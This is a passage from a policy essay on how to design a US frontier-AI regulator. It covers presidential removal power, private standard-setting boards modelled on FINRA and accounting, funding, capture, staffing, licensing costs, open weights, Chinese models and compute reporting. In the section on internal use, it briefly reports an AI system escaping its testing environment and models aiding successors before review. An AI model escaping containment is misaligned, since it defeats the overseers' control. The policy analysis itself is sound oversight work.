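Sunstein suggests that a president publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. Breaking that promise would be embarrassing and might make developers less willing to trust the government, but a president near the end of a term has little reason to care about that, and the promise wouldn't bind the next president. Trump fired FTC commissioners when a statute still protected them, so a promise probably wouldn't have stopped him.

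Congress could instead require the president to give it notice and reasons before removing an official. It already requires 30 days' notice, with reasons, for the removal of inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside departments. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving notice. A judge later found the firings unlawful but didn't give the inspectors general their jobs back.

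Rules governing how an AI regulator makes decisions look more promising than limits on firing its commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A statute could forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and require a written decision based on the test results. The president could fire a commissioner who refused to approve such a model, but the replacement would still have to explain the approval. If the tests showed that the model gave substantial help, a court could overturn the approval.

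However, somebody would have to sue before a court could step in. A developer whose model the agency refuses can easily show an injury. A citizen who fears a dangerous approval usually can't, because federal courts require a specific harm that has happened or is about to happen. A competitor that would lose customers has a better chance. Courts would therefore protect companies from unfair refusals more reliably than they would protect the public from improper approvals.

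Deadlines raise a similar problem, because the statute has to specify what happens if the agency misses one. If a missed deadline counted as approval, as it did under the 1938 drug law, a president could get a model released by telling officials to do nothing, but if it counted as refusal, officials could block a company they disliked by doing nothing. A court order to decide within, say, ten days would avoid both problems if a judge could issue it quickly enough.

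Congress could also set a quorum for decisions or require more than a bare majority. If a five-member commission had two members from the opposition party and needed four votes, at least one of those two would have to agree. The president could fire both, but the commission couldn't then act until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

Whether that would restrain the president depends on what happens to models in the meantime. Under a licensing regime like the MONITOR Act's, an empty commission would hold up every new model, so a president who wanted releases would have a reason to keep the seats filled. But if a commission had to issue emergency orders like the FRONTIER Act's, the president could disable it by firing its members. For example, the Federal Election Commission needs four out of six votes for most important decisions, and it could no longer penalise anyone after losing its quorum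 in 2025.

The agency's testers might get stronger protection from removal than its leaders. Older rulings let Congress limit the removal of some lower officials appointed by department heads, and in *Slaughter* the court neither overruled those cases nor clearly preserved them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. A chief scientist who only reported test results would probably have a better claim to protection than an official who wrote rules and ordered recalls.

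It might be safer to separate testing models from deciding whether to block them. Roberts distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress to legislate. The Government Accountability Office already works this way for Congress, and its head serves for 15 years and doesn't answer to the president. A similar office could test models and publish its findings, and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a model. The president could still control that decision but couldn't fire the people who wrote the findings. However, the office would need access to models before release. If a company refused, Congress might have to issue a subpoena or leave the Commerce Department to compel access.

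### Rules from outside the federal government

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, sees *Slaughter* as a reason not to have the federal government set the standards. He wants a private board to write them and independent auditors to check that developers comply, as in accounting.

Accounting bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write common standards. Gadinis describes it as a club for its first quarter century. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed, so in 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no say over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The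 United States uses a separate private board with a similar design.

No president can fire the members of such a board, because they aren't federal officials. They could also revise a test without going through federal rule-making. Gadinis argues that AI companies have already built much of what the auditors would inspect, including safety frameworks and internal review committees. Microsoft's committee for sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019.

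But politicians have pressured accounting boards too. In 1994 the US board wanted companies to count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced the profits they reported. Technology companies objected, and the Senate voted 88–9 for a resolution against the plan. The board backed down and didn't impose the rule for another ten years. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of the House threatened to act if the board didn't relax its rules on valuing banks' assets. The board relaxed them three weeks later.

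A private board also needs a government to make companies follow its standards. The SEC enforces private accounting standards, but the president can now probably dismiss its commissioners at will. If officials could drop an AI standard whenever it stopped a popular model, the board's independence would achieve little. Giving the board its own power to punish companies would raise a constitutional problem. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up a private non-profit body to inspect and discipline auditors. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the body's members were too protected from removal by the president, because they were using government power.

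Accountants also had centuries of bookkeeping to build on, whereas much of the science of testing AI is new. A private AI board might do best to start where people already know what good practice is, such as access to weights, incident records and test documentation.

State regulators are better protected from a president, who can't fire them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. A state can also protect officials from its own governor. Members of California's Public Utilities Commission serve staggered six-year terms, and the legislature can remove one only by a two-thirds vote in both houses. California could give an AI commission similar protection, though it might need to amend its constitution. But state officials would not automatically have access to classified information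 about weapons.

The federal government could still interfere with state regulation. Congress can override state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State politicians also face pressure, especially in California, where several of the AI companies are based and pay taxes. State regulation is therefore most useful as a backup. If a president told a federal agency to ignore a danger, California officials could still demand documents and go to court.

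### Europe's bank and its AI office

The European Union gives its central bankers more protection than the Fed's governors have. Its treaties forbid the leaders of the European Central Bank (ECB) from taking instructions from national governments or EU institutions. Members of the bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, so they can't seek reappointment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, and only if the bank's own governing bodies ask it to.

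The heads of national central banks in the euro area have related protection, which the court has enforced. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency suspended the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, over a bribery allegation. The court cancelled the suspension the next year because Latvia hadn't supplied enough evidence. The protection shields honest governors from invented charges, but it could also keep a dishonest one in office for months.

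The EU AI Office has no such protection. The European Commission created it in 2024 within its digital policy department, so its staff answer to the commissioners, who can reorganise it or replace its head. But the EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, which partly shields the office if, for example, a French minister wants it to be lenient with Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

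The EU's AI Office is less protected from the European Commission's other priorities. The Commission promotes European industry, negotiates trade with the United States and proposes changes to the AI Act. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. If Washington threatened tariffs over a large fine on an American developer, the commissioners who had to approve the fine would also be responsible for the trade talks. The company could challenge the fine in court, but outsiders would find it much harder to challenge a decision not to impose one.

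The EU could turn the AI Office into a separate agency through ordinary legislation, though its courts limit how much discretion such agencies may have. Giving the office the same protection as the ECB would require a treaty change, which all 27 member states would have to ratify.

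## Who would pay for the agency, staff it and profit from it?

The European Central Bank has its own income as well as treaty protection, so no parliament can punish it by cutting its budget. An AI agency would need outside funding, and whoever provided it would have some power over the agency.

### Four sources of money

| Source | Example | Who sets the amount | Main danger for an AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
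| Yearly appropriations | CAISI | Congress | Budget cuts and shutdowns |
| Its own income | Federal Reserve | The Fed's board | It would have almost nothing to earn |
| Fees on applicants | FDA drug reviewers | Congress, after the FDA bargains with drug companies | Companies gain a say in how reviewers work |
| Industry dues | FINRA | FINRA's board, under the SEC's eye | A few large members pay for most of it |

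Yearly appropriations keep an agency answerable to elected politicians, but they also let a committee chair punish it for an unpopular decision without changing any law. Congress also sometimes fails to pass a budget. During the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, the FDA couldn't accept new drug applications that required a fee, because it needs an appropriation even to collect fees. An AI licensing agency that couldn't accept applications would hold up every new model.

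The Fed is funded mostly by interest on the government bonds it owns. When it began losing money in 2022, it recorded the shortfall as an amount to recover from future profits and kept operating. An AI agency would own no bonds, but Congress could give it a share of the Fed's income, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, but Congress cut the bureau's maximum share by almost half the next year.

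That leaves the companies to pay. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings institutions, was funded by their fees. A Senate investigation found that one lender, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue from 2003 to 2008. Examiners reported hundreds of serious faults there, but their superiors took little formal action before the lender collapsed in September 2008. The fees may not explain this, since the Fed was just as slow with Silicon Valley Bank and didn't depend on it for funding. But if five AI developers shared an agency's costs equally, each would supply 20 per cent, a larger share than Washington Mutual's.

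Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would spread the cost by charging the companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the charge on to all their customers. If these companies took in $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $200 million. The levy would only partly dilute the developers' influence, because Google is both a developer and a large provider of computing power, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers.

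### What the drug fees bought

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, on condition that the money went to reviewing drugs and that appropriations weren't cut to offset it. An application with clinical data costs about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, although a small company usually pays nothing for its first. Most of the fee money now comes from a yearly charge on drugs already on sale. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs.

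The FDA roughly doubled its drug-review staff in about a dozen years. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the typical approval time had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after, a difference of about one drug.

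Carpenter's 2008 study of the target dates found a larger effect. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, but there were so few withdrawals that the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. The same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

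On these figures, patients probably gained from the fees, and the danger came more from the deadlines. An AI agency could in principle charge fees without committing to review deadlines. AI companies would resist that, because drug companies paid the fees to get faster reviews. Drug companies negotiate with the FDA over its review targets every five years, and the FDA would lose much of its staff if Congress let the fees lapse.

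For the first ten years, the FDA also couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. A similar rule would be worse for AI, because so much of the evidence emerges after release. A yearly charge on each developer would suit an AI agency better than a fee per model, since it would also fund inspections of models that a company uses only internally.

### How stockbrokers police themselves

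Most American firms that trade securities for the public have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body. Member firms employed 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026). They pay FINRA a share of their gross income and a charge on trades, with a minimum yearly fee of $1,200. FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion for 2026.

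FINRA's staff draft its rules and its board approves them. The rules generally also need approval from the SEC, which can rewrite them. The staff inspect firms, investigate complaints and bring disciplinary cases. A broker who contests a case gets a hearing and can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions, expelled four firms and barred 182 people, according to its *Key Statistics*.

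Ten of the board's 22 to 25 seats belong to the industry, one to the chief executive and the rest to public members. The public majority stems from a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and was too heavily influenced by Nasdaq's dealers, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC ordered the predecessor to bring in more outsiders.

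On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members on its board by one or two seats. It argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff decide whom to punish. Both points are reasonable, but people from the industry would still hold most of the votes on the industry's own rules.

FINRA's critics say it is too lenient with large firms. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, said some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that small brokers have long complained that FINRA picks on firms that can't fight back. In the first year that it could label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none. SLCG, a consulting firm, identified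 at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though it advises securities litigators and so has an interest in finding bad brokers.

By a law firm's count, FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or less enforcement effort. Total fines rose, but they would have fallen 15 per cent without one $26 million penalty against the broker Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. FINRA's fines that year totalled $74.2 million, about half the $150 million in rebates to member firms shown in its accounts. The rebates give an idea of how small the fines are for the industry as a whole, though they don't cancel anybody's penalty.

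Academic evidence is also unflattering. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to study financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those dismissed were working in the industry again within a year.

FINRA has missed large frauds too. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. But SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997 and hadn't stopped him either, so it isn't clear that a government regulator would do better.

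### Should AI have a FINRA?

The Treasury and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want an AI regulator of this kind. Thomas gives the fullest argument for one. Like Gadinis, he thinks a private board could move quickly and that the president could not dismiss it. It could also pay market salaries, and its member firms would want it to inspect their rivals. If the board was slow to write a rule, the supervising agency could set a deadline and, if the board missed it, write the rule itself.

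Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three seats and cites FINRA's board as a precedent. Three months after his article appeared, FINRA asked to give industry the majority. His design may still be sound, but the request suggests Congress should write the independent majority into the statute, so that a later board couldn't ask a friendly regulator to remove it.

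The Cato Institute doubts that self-regulation would stay fast. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" while the stock exchanges governed themselves. Self-regulation worked less well than he hoped, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Courts have since added limits. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC reviews the case. In June 2026, another appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

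Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably insist on at least as much government review. Cato would therefore split the work among several private bodies. One might test for hacking risks under the government's cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks under the health department, while public officials decided whether to punish a company or stop a release.

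Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute and a former Treasury official, criticises the idea from the left in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026). Drawing on the history of financial regulation, he worries that the rules could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He accepts self-regulation as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", but not as a substitute for one. In *Fear Itself* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins, the institute's president, wants workers and civil society involved too.

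Steele and Cato have very different politics, but neither would let a private body make the final decisions. The small number of AI developers is another reason not to. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little loss of dues. An AI body with five members might lose a fifth of its income by expelling one, and would shut down one of the world's leading developers. Its members would know that it would hesitate to expel them. A private body could still do useful work on technical standards and routine inspections.

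### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He wrote that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". For example, an industry can use the state's power to keep out competitors or keep prices high.

His explanation doesn't require bribery. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $10 a year each and brings five companies $200 million each. The total gains and losses are equal, at $1 billion. Hardly anybody will read a draft regulation to save $10, but each company could spend tens of millions on lawyers and still come out ahead, so the officials mostly hear from the companies.

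Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States with more lorries on farms tended to allow heavier loads, as did states where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. The theory fits other cases poorly. Drug companies opposed much of the 1962 law, and within a decade of Stigler's article Congress had deregulated airlines and road haulage, although most of the companies objected.

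An AI agency would be vulnerable to industry influence even if nobody lobbied it, because it would need things that only the developers have. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that outside testers now get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Most of the people who can test a frontier model properly work for private companies. The tests also take a lot of computing power, which the developers have. Officials who learn everything they know about AI from five companies may come to see its risks as those companies do, even if nobody acts dishonestly.

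A legal right of access would remove the most obvious dependence. Public computing capacity would help with another, and the UK AI Security Institute already has priority on British public supercomputers. But developers are reluctant to let model weights leave their servers, so officials would probably still run many tests there. The agency would use public machines mainly to develop its tests and examine models with open weights.

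Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing equipment, but none of its money would go to the people who define what "safe" means. They compare evaluators paid by the developers they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated.

Competition among evaluators could make that problem worse, since developers would shop around for the most lenient one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories that had to hire private pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard,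 and the factories cut their pollution. An AI agency could assign evaluators in the same way, although rechecking a judgement about dangerous capabilities is harder than repeating a pollution reading.

### Who would take the job?

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. The main US civil service pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000. Thomas argues that only a private body could compete for these engineers, because Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million.

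Congress has narrowed the pay gap before. The main bank regulators have set their own pay scales since 1989, and a 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientists as much as the president's $400,000 salary. The British institute recruited its technical staff at well below industry pay, so some good people will accept lower pay for work they consider important. A hundred evaluators would cost $40 million a year at the FDA's maximum and $100 million at Thomas's rate, which equals the entire annual budget that the June House draft would have given CAISI.

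Staff may also leave to work for the industry they regulated. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who later became the FDA's vaccine chief, traced 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA and found that 15 had gone to work for or advise drug companies. The finding doesn't show whether the hope of a job had made them lenient.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that bank regulators were more likely to move to private firms when enforcement was strict, perhaps because banks then needed people who understood the rules. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The patent result is more worrying for an AI licensing agency, because the agency's reviewers would also decide on applications from possible employers.

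Cooling-off rules make officials wait before taking certain jobs. A senior bank examiner, for example, can't work for a bank within a year of leading its examination. For AI, a ban covering only one company would leave an evaluator free to join its competitors, but a ban covering all AI companies would put off recruits, since a year away from frontier models is a long time. The agency could pay people during the ban. If 25 evaluators earning $400,000 left each year, full pay would cost $10 million a year.

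Rules against past ties can also go too far. The Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall then ran CAISI for about three months before resigning in July 2026, Kahn reports. An agency that rejects everyone who has worked for a leading developer will lose many of the people who know how the models work. It would do better to hire them and keep them off their former employer's cases for a year or two.

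### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2023 that AI licensing would entrench the largest companies and delay useful products. Writers at Cato have made similar arguments. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over many products, while a new company has to pay for them before it has sold anything.

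The history of drug regulation supports them. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that the FDA's tougher rules had badly damaged research productivity at small American drug companies. Productivity at large companies fell only modestly, and they gained sales because they faced less competition. Small firms still discover many new drugs but often sell them to a large company that can afford the final trials.

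Going first can also put a company at a disadvantage. Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited about seven months longer for approval than the first company to follow it. Small firms were less likely to go first. Approval was quicker once the FDA had published clear guidelines for that type of device. An AI agency could therefore reduce this delay by publishing its requirements early.

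The evidence from banking that regulation keeps out new firms is weaker. Before the financial crisis, investors started about 100 new American banks a year. In the years after it they started almost none, and many people blamed the new regulations. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Fed, estimated that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused at least three-quarters of the fall even without those regulations.

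Supporters of licensing reply that it would apply only above a threshold, so small developers would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require independent verification only of the largest developers. Thomas adds that taking part costs very little compared with frontier computing.

A rough calculation mostly supports his view. A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶, the usual American threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. If compliance cost $10 million, it would add about 7 per cent to a newcomer's bill for one such model, but only 0.1 per cent to the spending of a company with a budget of $10 billion a year. Larger companies would therefore have an advantage, but an extra 7 per cent probably wouldn't stop anybody who had already raised $140 million.

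Waiting could cost a newcomer far more. A company that spends $1 billion a year and has only one model to sell would spend about $120 million during a 45-day review, while an established rival could support itself by selling last year's model. Testing during training would shorten the wait. The agency could also put a company's first application at the front of the queue.

An AI company might keep its spending just below the threshold for needing a licence, much as many French companies stop growing at 49 employees because extra labour rules begin at 50. The leading companies would then have one fewer challenger. Small firms that build products on a licensed model would need no licence themselves, but they would have to wait for the model to get one. Established companies would also want to influence the threshold, so Thomas would have the supervising agency set it instead of the industry's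 own body.

### What does a delay cost?

Drug reviews can delay a medicine by years, while most of the AI bills of 2026 provide for reviews lasting weeks. A 45-day review of the model in the earlier example, which is worth an extra $12 billion a year to its users, would cost them about $1.5 billion. The review would justify that cost if it lowered the chance of a $500 billion disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. A careful review might well achieve that for a model with strong biological or hacking abilities. It almost certainly wouldn't for a model with no dangerous abilities beyond those of older models, so a short check should be enough for those.

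The sum leaves out some people whom the delay would hurt, such as patients waiting for a treatment that the model might help to find. Restrictions on models can also hurt network defenders. According to a Fortune headline in Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model to fight an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models got in the way. A licensing agency would create the same problem if it held back a model's defensive abilities along with its dangerous ones, unless it approved the model for vetted defenders before other users.

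## Which models would the agency be unable to reach?

Hugging Face could turn to a Chinese model because its developer had published the weights for anyone to download. An American licensing requirement would not have bound that developer. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the weakness of AI testing the two biggest obstacles to approval regulation. They argue that approval works only if someone can detect unapproved activity and there is an organisation to punish for it.

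### Who enforces drug approval?

The FDA gets a lot of help enforcing its rules. A company can't earn much from an unapproved medicine, because pharmacies won't stock it and insurers pay only for drugs on their approved lists. Carpenter and Ezell describe the insurance market as a de facto regulator. Doctors also risk their careers if they prescribe recklessly, and customs officers can stop parcels at the border. Some people still treat themselves with supplements or home-grown cannabis, but a company with a new cancer drug has no practical way to sell it without approval.

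Prescriptions, insurers and customs checks help a drug regulator enforce its decisions, but people can download an AI model without going through any of them. An AI agency could fine a developer with offices and customers in the United States, so OpenAI and Google would probably obey it. It would have much more trouble controlling models whose weights are published, models built abroad, and models that a company uses but never sells.

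### Weights that anyone can copy

The FDA tracked down nearly all the Elixir Sulfanilamide, but an AI agency couldn't do the same with a published model, because the developer has no list of who has copies and can't switch those copies off.

Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that they can do this to a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An agency should therefore test an open-weight model without its safeguards, since any serious attacker would remove them.

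Publishing a model's weights also raises the standard of proof a cautious regulator should want. Suppose a safe model would bring $1 billion of benefits a month for a year, and an unsafe one would do $1 billion of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after one bad month, the harm is $1 billion, and the approval rule requires only a 1/(1 + 12), or 8 per cent, chance that the model is safe. If the weights are public, the harm continues all year, and the required chance rises to 12/(12 + 12), or 50 per cent.

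A developer could host a model for six months before publishing its weights. That would reveal accidents and common kinds of misuse, but because the safeguards would be on, it would be weak evidence of what people will do without them.

Congress could also require sites that share models to check that a large model has been approved before listing it, and require cloud companies to stop running models that officials have banned. This would deter businesses and casual users, but it wouldn't affect somebody who already had the file, or got it from a friend, and ran it on private hardware.

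A technical remedy would be better if it worked. Researchers at the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) discussed safeguards that start in pretraining, when a developer filters dangerous material out of the data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing material, which takes more effort than removing its refusals. Filtering probably works better against misuse involving pathogens than against hacking, because a model that writes good software already has most of the skills it needs to attack software.

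Any restriction on open weights would reduce their benefits. Companies like being able to adapt an open model and keep their customers' data on their own servers, and outside researchers can study one without asking its developer. Blocking an American open model also prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable Chinese one.

### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb told them that a version of Alibaba's Qwen helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

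Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so a regulator looking for sales by Chinese developers would have found none. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold its Composer 2 model under its own name. The public learned that it was built on a Chinese model only when an independent developer worked it out.

The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese network equipment. DoorDash's evidence is less alarming. The company thought replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

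*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product for buyers. These measures would make large buyers do some of the policing that insurers do for drugs. But a supplier can leave a model off the list, and a renamed, retrained copy may be hard to recognise.

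The chairmen worry about both economic dependence and attacks, and a purchasing ban mainly addresses dependence. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. A ban also wouldn't stop criminals from using the models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean financial institutions this autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

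A more serious problem for a licensing agency is how quickly open models catch up. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

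If five months is typical, refusing to approve a model with dangerous hacking skills only delays the spread of those skills. The delay still helps, because software companies can use the withheld model to find and fix flaws in their products first. It would help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in five months.

Congress is also trying to promote American open models. A bill that advanced in September would encourage their use while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A strict licensing agency could work against this policy by making the weights of American models harder to publish. The agency might reduce the conflict by promptly approving open models that add no dangerous abilities beyond those of models people can already download.

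China's government could narrow the gap by restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which it has reportedly considered. That would affect only future models, because companies can keep using weights they have already downloaded.

### Before anyone can buy the model

Since the thalidomide disaster, drug companies have had to show the FDA their plans before they test a new drug on people. American AI developers face no such check before they use a new model internally.

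A model can do harm without ever going on sale. It can escape its testing environment, as a leading system did in July 2026, or thieves can steal its weights. It may also help to build a more capable successor before officials have examined it. ARI's plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, therefore counts internal use as deployment. Developers would have to report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, and disclose any important change within four business days. In an emergency, senior officials could halt the development or internal use of a model for 72 hours, and would then have to ask a court to extend the halt.

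The SAFE Act would go further and have evaluators test a model before staff could use it. Deciding when use begins is difficult because developers have to run a model to test it, and they produce many intermediate versions during training. If each version needed approval before anybody could run it, research would nearly stop.

A more practical rule would depend on what the model is allowed to do. Staff could freely test it in a sealed environment, but would need the agency's approval before it could change the company's software, use the internet or start training runs without a person's permission. That approval could cover a series of similar versions, much as the agency might approve a change plan for a product on sale.

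Violations would be hard to spot, because an internal model has no customers to complain. Officials would depend on resident evaluators, the company's logs and employees willing to report their employer. ARI would protect such employees by law. None of this would help with a developer the agency didn't know existed.

### Can computing providers spot a training run?

Carpenter and Ezell point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the company supplying it may notice. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 32,000 chips for 90 days. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. Congress could extend that requirement to all customers and have the agency check the reports against its list of registered developers.

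Better training methods would gradually weaken this check. The table assumes that the computing needed to train a model of the same ability halves every year, while the chips and their price of $2 an hour stay the same.

| Years from now | Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | $35 million |
| 4 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | $9 million |

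After four years, many more customers could afford the run, and it would look much like their other work. The agency could lower its reporting threshold to match, but would then receive many more reports of harmless runs. Faster chips would make the problem worse.

ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. But its plan covers only developers that have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. On the table's assumptions, a newcomer could train today's frontier model two years from now for about a third of that and stay exempt, even if the regulator had lowered the computing threshold.

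Developers could also avoid detection by splitting a training run among several providers, each of which would see only part of it, or by telling a provider that the chips are being used to answer customers' questions. Google owns its data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. The US government can't require a data centre in China to report anything. Reporting by providers would probably catch a careless newcomer for the next few years, but it shouldn't be the only check.

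### How bank and drug regulators handle borders

Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries with weaker rules might attract AI laboratories and data centres. They think common minimum rules matter far more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread widely. But they don't assume that countries will compete to be lenient. Europe long had looser drug rules than the United States, but moved towards the American standard.

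Bank supervisors agree on minimum rules through the Basel Committee, whose charter gives it no "formal supranational authority". Its 45 members, from 28 jurisdictions, are expected to write its standards into national rules, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial supervisor, KNF. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that many countries outside the committee also adopt the standards.

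Countries have a practical reason to supervise their banks well. Before a foreign bank can open a branch in the United States, the Federal Reserve considers how well the bank's home country supervises it, so a bank that is weakly supervised at home can lose business abroad.

Governments can still be slow to adopt international standards. Central Banking's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* reports that the United States and some emerging markets fell behind others in adopting the last part of Basel III, the standards agreed after the 2008 crisis. American banks also object to how such standards are set. Two writers from their trade association argued that international standards raise "serious problems of accountability and transparency" when they become binding on American firms, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel reforms reveal shortcomings of international standard-setting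 process* (2023). The banks wanted lighter rules, but Tucker's concern about unelected power also applies here, because voters have even less influence over a committee in Switzerland than over their own central bank.

Drug regulators share methods more than decisions. Through the International Council for Harmonisation, they and the drug industry agree on how companies should run trials and report results. A guideline adopted in January 2025 sets a common standard so that regulators can accept trial data from one another's countries, according to GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials* (2025). The FDA (2025) publishes it as nonbinding guidance and credits the council's guidelines with substantially reducing duplicate clinical studies.

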